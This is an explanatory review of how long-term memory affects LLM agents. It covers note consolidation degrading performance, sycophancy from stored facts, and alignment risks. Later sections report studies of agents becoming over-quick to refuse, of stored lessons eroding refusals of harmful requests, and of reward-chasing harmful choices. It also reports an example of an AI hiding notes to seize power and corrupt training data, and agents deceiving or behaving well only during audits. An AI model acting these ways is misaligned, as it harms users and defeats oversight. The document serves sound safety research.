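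The language model was Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Its store was a dictionary that held the symbols on the tape, the current position, and one prompt for each state of the machine. A short program repeated the following steps:

1. Fetch the prompt for the current state and insert the symbol at the current position.
2. Send the prompt to the language model.
3. Find the instructions in the model's output, such as "write 1, move right, go to state C", and update the store.
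4. Stop if the next instruction is "halt".

Suppose the machine starts in state A at position 42, and the tape contains only zeros. The first four calls are:

| Call | State | Position | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 42 | 0 | 0 | Right | B |
| 2 | B | 43 | 0 | 1 | Right | C |
| 3 | C | 44 | 0 | 0 | Left | G |
| 4 | G | 43 | 1 | 1 | Left | G |

The fourth call can read the 1 that came from the second call because the store carries it over, even though the second call's text is no longer in the context window.

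With 15 states and two symbols, there are 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, so there are 29 different prompts. Schuurmans turned off randomness in the model's output, ran all 29 and got the right output each time. The rest of the proof is by induction. If the store matches the Turing machine's tape before a step and the model gives the right output, the store still matches afterwards. So it matches after any number of steps, provided the store can grow without limit.

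The proof shows what is possible but is little evidence of skill. Each call to the model is equivalent to looking up one row in a table, so a 29-row table could replace all 540 billion parameters. The algorithm must already be on the tape, and the model does nothing to find it. Even the lookups were difficult. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle, and some other models failed. He couldn't get reliable results from "if this, do that, otherwise do something else" instructions, so he used simpler ones.

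*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) adds that the result is weaker because a separate program has to parse the model's output and manage the store. It also argues that a language model can reach the same universality by generating text, without a separate store. A store may still be very useful in practice, but it isn't enough to make an agent competent. The agents that failed every travel task in MemoryArena had a model, a loop and a store that they could read and update, much the same components as in the proof.

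## When does memory make a model perform worse?

Memory can make a model perform worse, for example when its notes contain a bad lesson or when it brings up an accurate fact at the wrong moment. An agent whose search misses a stored fact is usually no worse off than an agent without memory. The most detailed evidence of harm concerns agents that keep rewriting their own notes.

### How good notes go bad

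Many agents learn in a loop. The agent attempts a task, then a language model extracts a lesson from the record of the attempt and rewrites the agent's notes to include it. The agent starts the next task with the new notes in its context window. This is consolidation in the agent sense, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Suppose Tomás's assistant works this way. After the trouble with the walnut cake, its notes read "Ana is allergic to nuts, so order her a lemon cake." Then Ben, who can't eat dairy, has a birthday, and the note becomes "Check for allergies such as nuts and dairy before ordering a cake." After a late delivery it becomes "Confirm the guests' needs and the delivery time before ordering food." Each rewrite is sensible, but Ana's allergy is no longer in the notes. If the assistant has also deleted the dated log, it can't recover that information.

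*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this loop on ARC-AGI puzzles, which are older and simpler than the games in ARC-AGI-3. A solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles came from known families and had correct solutions written as code, so the researchers could tell when the model mixed up lessons from different families.

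One paper tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it had already solved without memory. The model first updated its notes from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, one at a time, for ten rounds. With these notes, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its notes in a single pass over all the solutions, it solved 18. The paper's abstract gives the failure rate after the ten rounds as 54%, but the detailed results show about 47%.

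The fall from 19 solved puzzles to 10 probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They also tested a wider set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least five of ten runs. It averaged 58.5% on these, so it could have solved no more than five of them in all ten runs. If the 33 include the original 19, as seems likely, the starting score of 100% was partly luck.

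On the wider set, accuracy fell almost 17 points, from 55.1% after one round of consolidation to 38.5% after ten. This is a fairer measure because the model used notes both times. After the first round, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs but solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The early notes apparently made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

### Is the rewriting to blame?

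Errors in the solutions can't explain the decline, because every solution that went into the notes was correct. The same model also wrote the notes with the same prompts, whether in one pass or many. The length of the input doesn't explain the decline either, since accuracy fell by less than 4 points when Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with other puzzles to about 790,000 tokens.

The strongest control left out consolidation altogether. On new puzzles from the same families, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with the worked solutions in its context window. The researchers then restricted what the model could do to its notes, with one puzzle per update:

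| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the worked solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but the table only partly supports this. Banning edits raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes as well raised it by another 20. So a model that reads its earlier lessons may distort new ones even if it never edits the old text. Hiding old notes did not help when each update covered eight puzzles, and the table's three middle figures seem to come from single runs on 50 puzzles. The evidence shows that the fault lies in repeated updating, which includes rewriting.

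In another test, the model could choose at each step whether to keep a worked solution, delete an entry or consolidate. According to the abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate, and agents that couldn't consolidate did just as well. The repeated runs don't show a doubling. After 400 steps, free choice scored 49.0% against 43.2% for forced consolidation with one puzzle per update, but 39.8% against 47.8% with eight and 55.4% against 59.0% with 32. In a separate, more convincing comparison, the researchers gave the solver only one of a free-choice agent's two stores. The worked solutions provided nearly all the benefit of memory, and the consolidated notes provided none.

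The notes went wrong when the model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle or dropped the condition under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a lesson about moving objects misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying anything. Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

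Stronger models don't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them a coding agent's tools and full control over their own notes:

| Model | No memory | Best score with notes | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline is expected after a score chosen as the best of several, and a single puzzle changes the score by two points. Still, three of the four models ended no better than they had been without memory. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, kept nearly half of its gain.

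These experiments favour raw records, because a worked solution to one puzzle is unusually helpful for another from the same family. The main tests also put every entry into the context window, so they don't show how well an agent would find the right one among years of records. Seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, declined from their best score in at least one setting, but these declines were on tasks such as shopping, not on recalling what a user had said. A system that keeps the original conversation linked to its notes, as LycheeMemory V2 does, might decline much less.

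### Copying old mistakes

Keeping raw records is safe only if the records are correct. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store each task with their answer and retrieve similar past tasks as examples. The closer a new task was to a stored one, the more the agent's new answer resembled the old answer. This helps when the old answer was right, but an agent that retrieves a wrong answer tends to repeat the mistake. It may then store the new answer too, which gives it another bad example to copy.

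The researchers compared four rules for what to store, mostly using GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a computer network.

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
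| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new, though only slightly on the network attack task. Storing only what a language model approved helped a lot with health records but not with driving. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. Its scores show what an agent could gain if it had feedback on which of its answers were right, but products in daily use often lack that feedback.

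A faulty lesson may come back after it is deleted. Suppose the assistant wrongly notes that Ana eats only lemon cake, and it orders lemon cake for her five times. Tomás deletes the note, but the log still lists those orders. When the assistant next looks for patterns in the log, it may well write the same note again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found that earlier faulty lessons were associated with later ones, which is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

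In a more direct test, all the agents could write guidance for the task at hand, and the only difference was whether they kept it for later tasks. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and only 26.7% when it stored it. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, fell from 96.0% to 92.7% when it stored the guidance. Both models also did better in the online shop when they discarded it.

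The paper's title overstates its results. Across nine combinations of model and task, agents that stored only lessons averaged 49.0%, compared with 40.6% for ReAct, which has no memory between tasks. But memory reduced performance in a few cases. In the worst case, ExpeL, an older method that stores lessons, cut Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%.

### Facts that have gone out of date

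A record can also be correct when the software saves it and wrong later. If Ana's doctor finds that only peanuts are a problem, the line "Ana (friend): nut allergy" is out of date. The assistant may retrieve that line every time and still give Tomás bad advice, such as refusing to suggest marzipan.

Xiong and colleagues group outdated records with others that look relevant but make poor examples. They delete records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently and records that have tended to lead to bad results. Combined with selective storage, this raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything. The deletion method depends on the agent learning how each task turned out, but Tomás may never mention that he would have liked marzipan. Deleting rarely used records could also remove the record of an allergy that matters once a year, while keeping an old address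 that the assistant retrieves every week.

Another option is to discount old information gradually, as Wang and colleagues did with feedback on which way of using past records had worked. They multiplied the weight of each result by $\gamma$ for every step of age. With $\gamma = 0.998$, which halves the weight after about 346 steps, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% of household tasks, compared with 88.7% with no discount. It completed 87.3% when the weight halved after 69 steps, but 90.0% when it halved after 34. The results don't follow a smooth curve, so they are weak evidence for any particular rate. Age is also a crude guide to whether a personal fact is still true, since Ana's birthday never changes but her address might.

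### Accurate memories in the wrong place

Stored facts can make an answer worse even when they are current and accurate. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways this happens. In one, the model applies a stored fact to an unrelated request. If Tomás asks how to treat a sore throat, for example, the assistant may build its advice around his years at music school. In the other, a stored opinion makes the model more agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. If his profile records that he thinks index funds are a scam, the assistant may endorse that view when he asks a neutral question about saving.

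PersistBench has 200 tests of intrusion, 200 of sycophancy, and 100 in which the model should use a memory. Each test consists of a question and 4 to 16 stored facts, which are placed in the model's instructions. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for intrusion and sycophancy, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. The researchers asked for three answers in each intrusion and sycophancy test and counted the test as failed if any of them failed. This rule raises the failure rates considerably. A model with an independent 20% chance of failure on each answer would fail $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, of the tests.

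The table therefore gives both rates for five of the 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the medians for the full group. The last column comes from single answers.

| Model | Intrusion, one answer | Intrusion, any of three | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
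| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 69.5% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 76% | 91% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 28% | 53% | 87% | 98% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o's low intrusion rate looks less impressive because the model also often ignored memories it should have used (last column). Claude Opus 4.5 shows that a model can use nearly all the helpful memories and still keep most irrelevant ones out of its answers, although neither model did well on sycophancy.

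Two controls suggest that the stored facts cause most of these failures. Sycophancy rates ranged from 59% to 100% across models with the original memories, and from 6% to 42% when Pulipaka and colleagues swapped in memories from other tests. With no memories, five models still averaged about 30%. Some of that 30% may be scoring error, because the judge could see the user's opinions even when the model couldn't.

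The rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers selected cases that made models fail. They used a search program that kept changing the facts and questions to find such cases, then kept the ones that also made other models fail. The judge was also a little too strict about intrusion. In a check of 52 answers, a person agreed with only 68% of the failures it flagged. The benchmark is better evidence about differences between models, and its rankings largely matched those of human raters.

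### Storing less, at better moments

In brain-imaging studies, activity in the hippocampus tends to peak when an event ends, and this response predicts how well people later remember the event. *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories* suggests a reason for this timing. In its simulations, a network made better predictions when it stored memories at the end of an event.

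Each event had 16 steps. At each step, the network received one feature of the situation, such as the weather, and had to predict what came next, such as a barista's mood. It was penalized for wrong predictions but could output "don't know" without penalty. The researchers then cleared its working memory and gave it a second event based on the same situation. To use what it had learned in the first event, it had to retrieve a stored snapshot of its internal state.

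The less successful networks stored a second snapshot midway through each event. The midway snapshot held less information, because the network had seen only half the features by then, but it often kept the network from retrieving the complete one. The network's internal state also reflected how far into an event it was, so early in the second event that state resembled the midway snapshot more than the final one. Incomplete snapshots were also easier to confuse with those of other events.

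Storing only at the end still worked better even when training included midway snapshots. However, the researchers set both storage rules by hand, so the network did not learn when to store.

The benefit here differs from the one in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, where the strictest rule kept wrong answers out of the store. The midway snapshots were accurate but incomplete, like the 18:05 entry about the walnut cake. An assistant could check each entry for errors and missing information before saving it. Forgetting might help people for a similar reason. Because of the fan effect, forgetting a few trivial facts about Ana could make her allergy easier to recall.

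### What the remedies cost

Filtering memories before they reach the model can prevent intrusion, but it also removes useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut intrusion from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it also raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%, which is nearly the same as switching memory off. When a second language model chose the memories instead, intrusion fell to 31% and failures to use a helpful memory rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, presumably because an opinion about index funds, for example, is relevant to a question about saving.

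Better instructions add almost no computation. The most successful ones were to judge how relevant each memory was and not to treat the user's opinions as facts. They worked well for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but three other models remained highly sycophantic. Instructions also helped with faulty notes on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where an automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. Part of the fix was to rely less on memory, since the new prompt had the model treat its notes as tentative hints.

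Keeping raw records avoids the damage from consolidation but takes up space. In Zhang and colleagues' test of long inputs, 400 puzzles with their solutions filled about 250,000 tokens, so a window of one million tokens would hold about 1,600. The researchers accept that agents will eventually need some consolidation and suggest doing it less often. Updating the notes after every 32 puzzles instead of after each one raised accuracy from 43.2% to 59.0%, still well below the 76.6% for raw solutions.

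Wang and colleagues' design keeps the raw records and writes guidance only when a task seems to need it. Before each task, the agent can use past records as they are, extract useful actions from successes, draw up a plan, or write warnings based on failures. It picks the method $\mu$ with the highest score:

$$U(\mu) = \hat r(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

Here $\hat r(\mu)$ is the method's average reward on similar past tasks, $N$ is the number of those tasks, and $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the method. The second term favours methods the agent has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly. The reward is the task's result minus 0.05 for each extra call to the model, so a success without written guidance counts as 1 and a success with one extra call counts as 0.95.

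The agent discards the guidance after the task. This design averaged 59.9% across the nine combinations of model and task, compared with 53.5% for agents that used only raw records and 49.3% for agents that stored both records and lessons. It also made the fewest model calls of the four memory designs tested, partly because some tasks took fewer steps. But Wang and colleagues counted calls rather than tokens, and a call that reads several full records can use many more tokens than one that reads a short note.

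## Can accumulated memories change a model's goals and values?

A bad note in memory can make an agent order the wrong cake without changing its aim. Some researchers worry that memory could also change an agent's aims, or at least how it pursues them. They treat this as a question of alignment, which is how well a model's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend.

### Herd's argument

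Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that memory can change an agent's conduct even if its trained values stay the same. He first argued that companies have good reason to build agents that learn as they work. A worker with amnesia like H.M.'s could follow written instructions, but even data entry involves recurring errors and odd cases that people learn to handle on the job. An agent that stores a solution also doesn't have to work it out again, or risk failing to find it the next time.

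Some of what these agents learn will affect how they apply their goals. A child who discovers that meat comes from killed animals may become a vegetarian because she already cared about animals. In Herd's AI example, an agent trained to value being helpful, harmless and honest to people concludes that "people" includes some AIs, and stores that belief. Its values are the same, but it now applies them very differently.

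Suppose Tomás's assistant has stored this belief, and he asks it to delete an old scheduling program that also runs on a language model. The assistant might refuse because it now counts the deletion as harming a person. Its weights haven't changed, and it would still describe its values in the same words.

Developers would like to block such beliefs, but Herd thinks it will be difficult to separate them from useful ones, because an agent that can learn which folder a report belongs in can also learn that lying gets results.

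The argument shows that this could happen, but not how often agents will form such beliefs or when a stored sentence will outweigh training. At the time, Herd knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind, and he called the evidence anecdotal. It included ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He suggested testing agents in simulated text environments, and other researchers have since run roughly this kind of experiment.

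### Three routes to new values

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post from a series on continual learning, describes three ways an agent's goals might change after release. One is through the incentives of its work. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards, and nobody has checked how those rewards affect its values. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or better at manipulating others when they work in sales.

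Reflection is another way a model's values could change. AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to mean an agent coming to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral views and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. This kind of simplification can lead someone to care more about animals. In an extreme form, it could also lead them to conclude that mass murder is justified because it ends suffering.

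Conflicts between goals could start this process. Suppose Ana asks Tomás's assistant whether he liked her present, and he didn't. The assistant has to weigh honesty against kindness and may put kindness first. If it has memory, it can save "kindness comes before honesty" and start every later conversation with that rule in memory.

Some researchers doubt that agents will question their highest goals, since an agent can work out how to do a task without asking whether it is worth doing. According to the post, however, agents will have to question their subgoals anyway, and other pressures may lead them to question their higher goals too. Some developers also invite reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes the values it wants the model to have and says it hopes Claude will endorse them after careful thought.

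The third route is spread between instances, the separate running copies of a model. Several copies of Anthropic's coding agent can already share one CLAUDE.md file, so a line that one copy adds can influence the others. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that this process favours dangerous values. Unlike other instances, one that wants long-term influence has a reason to make later instances share its values. Values that include a desire for influence are therefore more likely to be passed on, even if they are rare at first, and many of them are dangerous.

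In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually responds in a short-sighted way, such as by replacing meaningless filler text with more pleasant text. Occasionally it uses a memory that people can't read to leave a prominent note for later instances of itself. Over time, these notes could build up into a goal strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the company, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data of future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might even be justifiable.

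A made-up calculation shows how much a small advantage could matter. Suppose one note in a thousand promotes such a goal, and these notes increase by 10% relative to ordinary notes each time the agents rewrite their shared memory. After $n$ rewrites, the ratio of these notes to ordinary ones is

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 1.1^n$$

which passes 1 after 73 rewrites. If reviewers also remove a share $d$ of these notes each time, the growth factor becomes $1.1(1-d)$, and the notes die out when $d$ is above about 9%. So the argument depends on whether such notes multiply faster than people or other agents delete them. Mallen had no data on this, and he called the risk speculative because he knew of no clear example.

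*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, describes the closest observed case, in which chatbot personas persuaded users to post text online that would bring up the same persona in other people's chats.

### A new value or a new fact?

A model's behavior can change without its values changing. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes goal drift, where biases in memory move an agent away from its original instructions, from drift in stored knowledge and drift in skills. It proposes measuring knowledge drift by comparing the embeddings of the current memory and a trusted record. This measure could easily miss an important change, since "Ana can eat nuts" and "Ana can't eat nuts" probably have similar embeddings.

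Suppose Tomás's assistant starts buying the cheapest ingredients. If its notes record that he has lost his job, it is pursuing the same aim with new information. If it also starts writing shorter messages because he asked for them, only its style has changed. A change in values would better explain the behaviour if the assistant kept economising after Tomás corrected the note, and in unrelated tasks too. Deleting all the notes would also show whether the change depends on them.

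### Refusals before and after memory builds up

The most direct evidence comes from tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on real software bugs for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. Without the saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

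The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the notes caused the difference. But the model had no notes in the comparison condition, so we can't tell whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any long text about programming would have had a similar effect.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length. Their agents saved lessons only from harmless web and household tasks, and retrieved three at each step. In the control, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks each agent carried out.

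| Model | Web: no lessons | Web: lessons | Web: longer instructions | Household: no lessons | Household: lessons | Household: longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

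On average, the lessons raised the rate from 41% to 53% on web tasks and from 23% to 30% on household tasks. Longer instructions changed each average by less than two points. In a related test with a fixed set of lessons, all seven models got worse on all three benchmarks. These results are good evidence that the content of the lessons matters, although most of these models are now fairly old.

Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. Most often, the retrieved lesson described how to carry out a task, either in general terms or with a step that was harmless in other contexts, such as lighting something. But in 18 to 39% of the household cases, the lesson mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents may have become more able to complete the task without becoming more willing to do harm.

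The rest looks more like a habit of taking action than a new value. The lessons were all about getting things done, with no examples of when to stop, and retrieving more of them made GPT-4o less safe. Safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

### Learning from rewards

Shao and colleagues also tested the first route, incentives at work. They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback, and gave seven models a new request in each. On average, the models repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the company, in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without a history. In one case, the agent responded to a user who had been shot by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing.

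The researchers wrote these histories by hand so that past success would conflict with good judgment, so the rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also had Qwen2.5-72B build up its own history in a simulation of 100 customer-service exchanges. The agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. In the ten rounds before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The researchers used only ten test questions for each safety check, but the result suggests that a single incident can be enough to cause such a collapse.

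The refund agent may have been trying to satisfy customers all along and learned a crude way to do it. That would fit Herd's argument well, since a new belief would have changed how the agent pursued an old goal. The company loses money whichever explanation is right, but a bad belief might be easier to correct than a bad value.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) looked at how biased memories affect agents' use of tools. It scored how much worse the choices were with biased memories, $r_b$, and subtracted the score for the presence of memories alone, $r_n$:

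$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Biased memories made choices worse in every model tested, even when the memories came from a different scenario that shared no terms with the task, and even when only a small share of them were biased. This effect on unrelated tasks is closer to a changed preference than the refund case is. But the models may only have misjudged which memories were relevant, as they often did in PersistBench.

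### What models say about their values

Another approach is to ask a model for its views before and after it takes in new text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate another model for ten rounds, read long political texts, or research a topic online. They compared what the models said and which actions they chose before and after. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a model changed its position.

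| | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, statements | 54.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5, actions | 40.6 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, statements | 24.9 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, actions | 40.0 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4, statements | Not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4, actions | Not tested | 23.3 | 24.7 |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and safety questions, while the other two activities covered political issues, so the activity alone doesn't explain the difference between the columns. A model that changes its position in a debate may have heard a good argument, or may just be agreeable. All the text also stayed in the context window, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change would last if the assistant saved only a short note about the debate.

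The rows for statements and actions often differ. After online research, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 1.7% of cases but its action in 9.9%. The gap may exist only because its actions vary more from one attempt to the next, but it is still a reason not to rely on a model's statements about its values.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an agent's description of itself would restore its behaviour. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, started with a description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be decisive and avoid caveats, and the agent built up memories of a user who wanted fast answers. He then restored the original description but kept the memories. A judge model rated how strongly the answers to five workplace problems showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was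 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the shift that remained was

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

However, the user had asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so an agent that keeps giving that user quick answers is probably following a preference about style. The experiment also didn't include an agent that stored the same requests under the original description, so it doesn't show whether the edited description had any lasting effect of its own. In a second pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam couldn't separate the effect of the memories from a general effect of changing the context.

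*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) came closest to testing the second route, reflection. It placed 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert with scarce water. Each character had a fixed profile of its values and moral limits, and a second copy that it could revise. As in Generative Agents, reflection began when the importance ratings of new memories reached a threshold. The character was then shown both versions and some important memories, and prompted to decide whether to revise the copy.

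Over 40 steps, only 8 of 75 characters changed their profiles, five of them at the lowest of three thresholds. In earlier runs of up to 300 steps, the characters added 111 moral limits. The most common kind, 27 of them, concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." At each of the two lower thresholds in the 40-step study, the ruthless characters gained two limits that protected others.

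Most developers would welcome changes in this direction, but Ng and colleagues don't claim that the model's values improved. Seeing an old and a new version of itself may prompt a character to write a story of moral growth. The model's training to be helpful and harmless may also make it less likely to stay in a ruthless role. The researchers hadn't yet done a run without assigned characters, which could help separate these explanations, or tested whether the new limits predict what the characters do later.

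### Training, clearing and reflection

One reply to these concerns is that good character training could make a model's values hard to change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating a little of this training every day for agents whose weights keep changing. The evidence on current safety training is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' web tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest model with or without stored lessons, but its rate of harmful actions rose after it stored them. In the household tests, it was the least safe of the five models in the table, with or without lessons.

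Repairing a model after its weights have changed can also be difficult. Shao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained itself on coding tasks it made up. The model had become less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

Text memory is easier to undo, because the weights stay fixed. Tallam points out that restoring the original description and emptying the memory gives the model exactly the same input as before, so any remaining difference comes from chance. Mallen suggests clearing memories periodically, giving groups of instances separate memories, or running some instances without any. With these measures, agents also lose useful lessons or can't share them.

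Removing only the bad notes would be better, but it may not be possible. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each lesson was harmless by itself, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would probably have found nothing to delete. Text also has the disadvantage that an agent that wanted to spread what it had learned could copy a few files, which is much easier than stealing a model's weights.

A milder remedy is to tell the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. This raised the refusal rate of Shao and colleagues' coding agent from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss. In the cases with misleading feedback, it lowered the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

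Reflection might also improve an agent's values, as it sometimes does in people. An agent could notice that two of its rules conflict and find a better rule that covers both. Herd thinks repeated reflection might eventually make an agent's values stable, which he calls "value crystallization", but he doubts anyone can yet predict whether the result would be good. Asking the agent wouldn't settle the question, since an agent whose values had become worse would presumably approve of them.

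Memory can also make an agent more cautious. Zhao and colleagues added records from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories of harmless ones. In later tests, GPT-4o carried out far fewer harmful tasks when the added records included refusals than when they showed only harmful tasks it had completed. But it also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had become too quick to refuse.

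## Does memory make a model harder to test and monitor?

The coding agent that refused nearly all harmful requests without notes, but only about half with them, would have passed a safety test that started with an empty memory. Anyone who tests a model with long-term memory before release faces this problem. Memory can also help overseers, because they can read any record an agent keeps of what it did.

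DeChant (2025) discusses both sides of this question in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* and proposes four principles for making episodic memory safer.

### Four risks and four benefits

| | DeChant's argument | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: sustained deception | A long deception requires a record of what the agent did and what it told people | One experiment within a single session |
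| Risk: unwanted retention | Family members, companies or governments could use an agent's memories to spy on people | Follows from storing the information |
| Risk: unpredictable use | An agent may apply a memory where it doesn't belong | Analogy with human planning, and experiments with examples in prompts |
| Risk: situational awareness | An agent could learn when safety audits happen and behave well during them | Argument only |
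| Benefit: monitoring | Memories can show what an agent did when nobody was watching | Similarity to ordinary activity logs |
| Benefit: control | Inspectors can check how people use an agent, and operators can choose which memories guide it | Argument, partly from human planning |
| Benefit: explanation | To explain why an agent acted, people first need to know what it did | Argument only |
| Benefit: withholding | An agent can't look up its own history online, so its operator can keep it from the agent | Argument, and evidence that removing facts from weights is unreliable |

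An agent without memory can still deny everything, but it will have more trouble keeping an elaborate lie consistent. Suppose Tomás's AI assistant orders the wrong cake and tells him the bakery made the mistake. If he asks about the invoice a month later and the assistant has no record of what it told him, it will probably contradict its first story.

DeChant's evidence for this risk is an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, who put GPT-4 under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation. GPT-4 deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning. DeChant calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory. But the result is weak evidence about memory that lasts for months, because GPT-4 used the scratchpad within one session and may only have deceived more because it could reason first.

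DeChant's argument that agents may use memories unpredictably has held up better. He imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later enters the neighbour's apartment to get some, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission. He starts from the theory that people build plans from pieces of remembered events. He also cites research in which several hundred examples in a prompt overrode a model's safety training, and suggests that retrieved memories could do the same. In later experiments, saved lessons from harmless tasks made agents carry out harmful tasks more often, which supports his argument fairly well.

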